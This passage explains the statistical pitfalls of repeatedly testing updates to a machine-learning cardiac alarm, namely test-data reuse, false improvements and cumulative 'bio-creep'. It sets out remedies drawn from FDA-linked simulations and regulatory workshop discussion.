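After A fails, its engineers will want to study the 12 newly missed events in patients with atrial fibrillation. They add similar recordings to the training data, retrain the network and test it on the same 1,500 events. If it fails again, they try something else. Eventually a version passes, but passing this test is no longer strong evidence of how the network will perform on new patients.

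Suppose every new attempt really loses slightly more than two points in this group. Each would still have up to about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so 20 independent attempts would have up to about a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of producing at least one pass. Similar versions tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this figure, while choosing training data to fix particular test events raises it.

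Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed. Whenever one did, the developer adjusted the model further in the same direction. In 75% of runs, the tests approved at least one worse model. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a positive case above a negative one, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. This is close to a worst case, because the developer was deliberately exploiting a very small test set, but it shows that hiding the detailed results isn't enough protection.

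One remedy is to divide the permitted error rate equally among the planned tests. With a 5% limit and ten tests, each would use 0.5%. This makes good updates hard to approve, so Feng and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, let later tests reuse the share assigned to any update that passes. Their methods also account for how similar the updates are. In a simulation with up to 15 mostly beneficial updates, equal division approved an average of two, while their best method approved 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the researchers reused 500 admissions to test 15 updates to a model that predicted low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

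Choosing the best of several candidates on the test data causes a similar problem in a single round. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often an update that looked better on the data used to choose it was no better on separate data. Across five collections of tasks, this happened with 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates, and with 38% to 64% of those whose apparent gain was half a point or less. A's overall gain of 0.2 points would fall in this second group. Most of the tests used decision-tree models rather than neural networks, and the count includes ties, but small gains are probably unreliable more widely. Sunaryono's remedy is to choose each candidate on one part of the data, judge it on another, and accept it only if the lower bound on its gain exceeds a margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%.

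The most reliable remedy is new data. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* suggests rotated holdouts, in which evaluators regularly replace the test cases they hold back. Silent running supplies new events, and the manufacturer can move the old ones into the training set. However, participants in the MHRA workshop noted that a new test set can change the reference point. If the new events are harder, an update may seem worse only because the test has changed. The manufacturer can avoid this by running the original version on the new events too.

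### Small losses that add up

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the alarm every six months and compares each version only with the one before, and that each update lowers the true sensitivity by half a percentage point. With 1,500 new events and about 63 disagreements, such an update would pass the two-point test about four times in five. After eight such releases, sensitivity would have fallen from 92% to 88%, twice the permitted loss, although every update had passed.

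Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using a five-point margin. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. When the policy compared each model with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. They designed the sequence to cause this decline, so it doesn't show how often bio-creep happens in practice.

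Comparing each model with the original prevented most of the loss, and sensitivity ended at 77.9%. But this comparison doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy that compared each model only with the original kept approving models that had lost earlier gains, and sensitivity ended at about 75%. Sensitivity ended at about 80% with a policy that compared each model with every approved version.

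For the alarm, that means testing each update against the original and every release since. The comparison uses only the alarms each version raises, so a new architecture doesn't reset the accumulated loss. If four retrainings had already used up 1.5 points of the margin, a transformer that lost another point would fail against the original even if it passed against its predecessor.

The original version will eventually become a poor reference as patients, sensors and treatments change. Participants in the MHRA workshop agreed that manufacturers should track cumulative change, but were unsure when it should trigger a reassessment or make the product count as a new one. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automatic policy for approving updates in between. The version that passed the review could then become the new reference,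 provided that the reviewers had accepted any loss since the original and hadn't just started measuring change from zero again.
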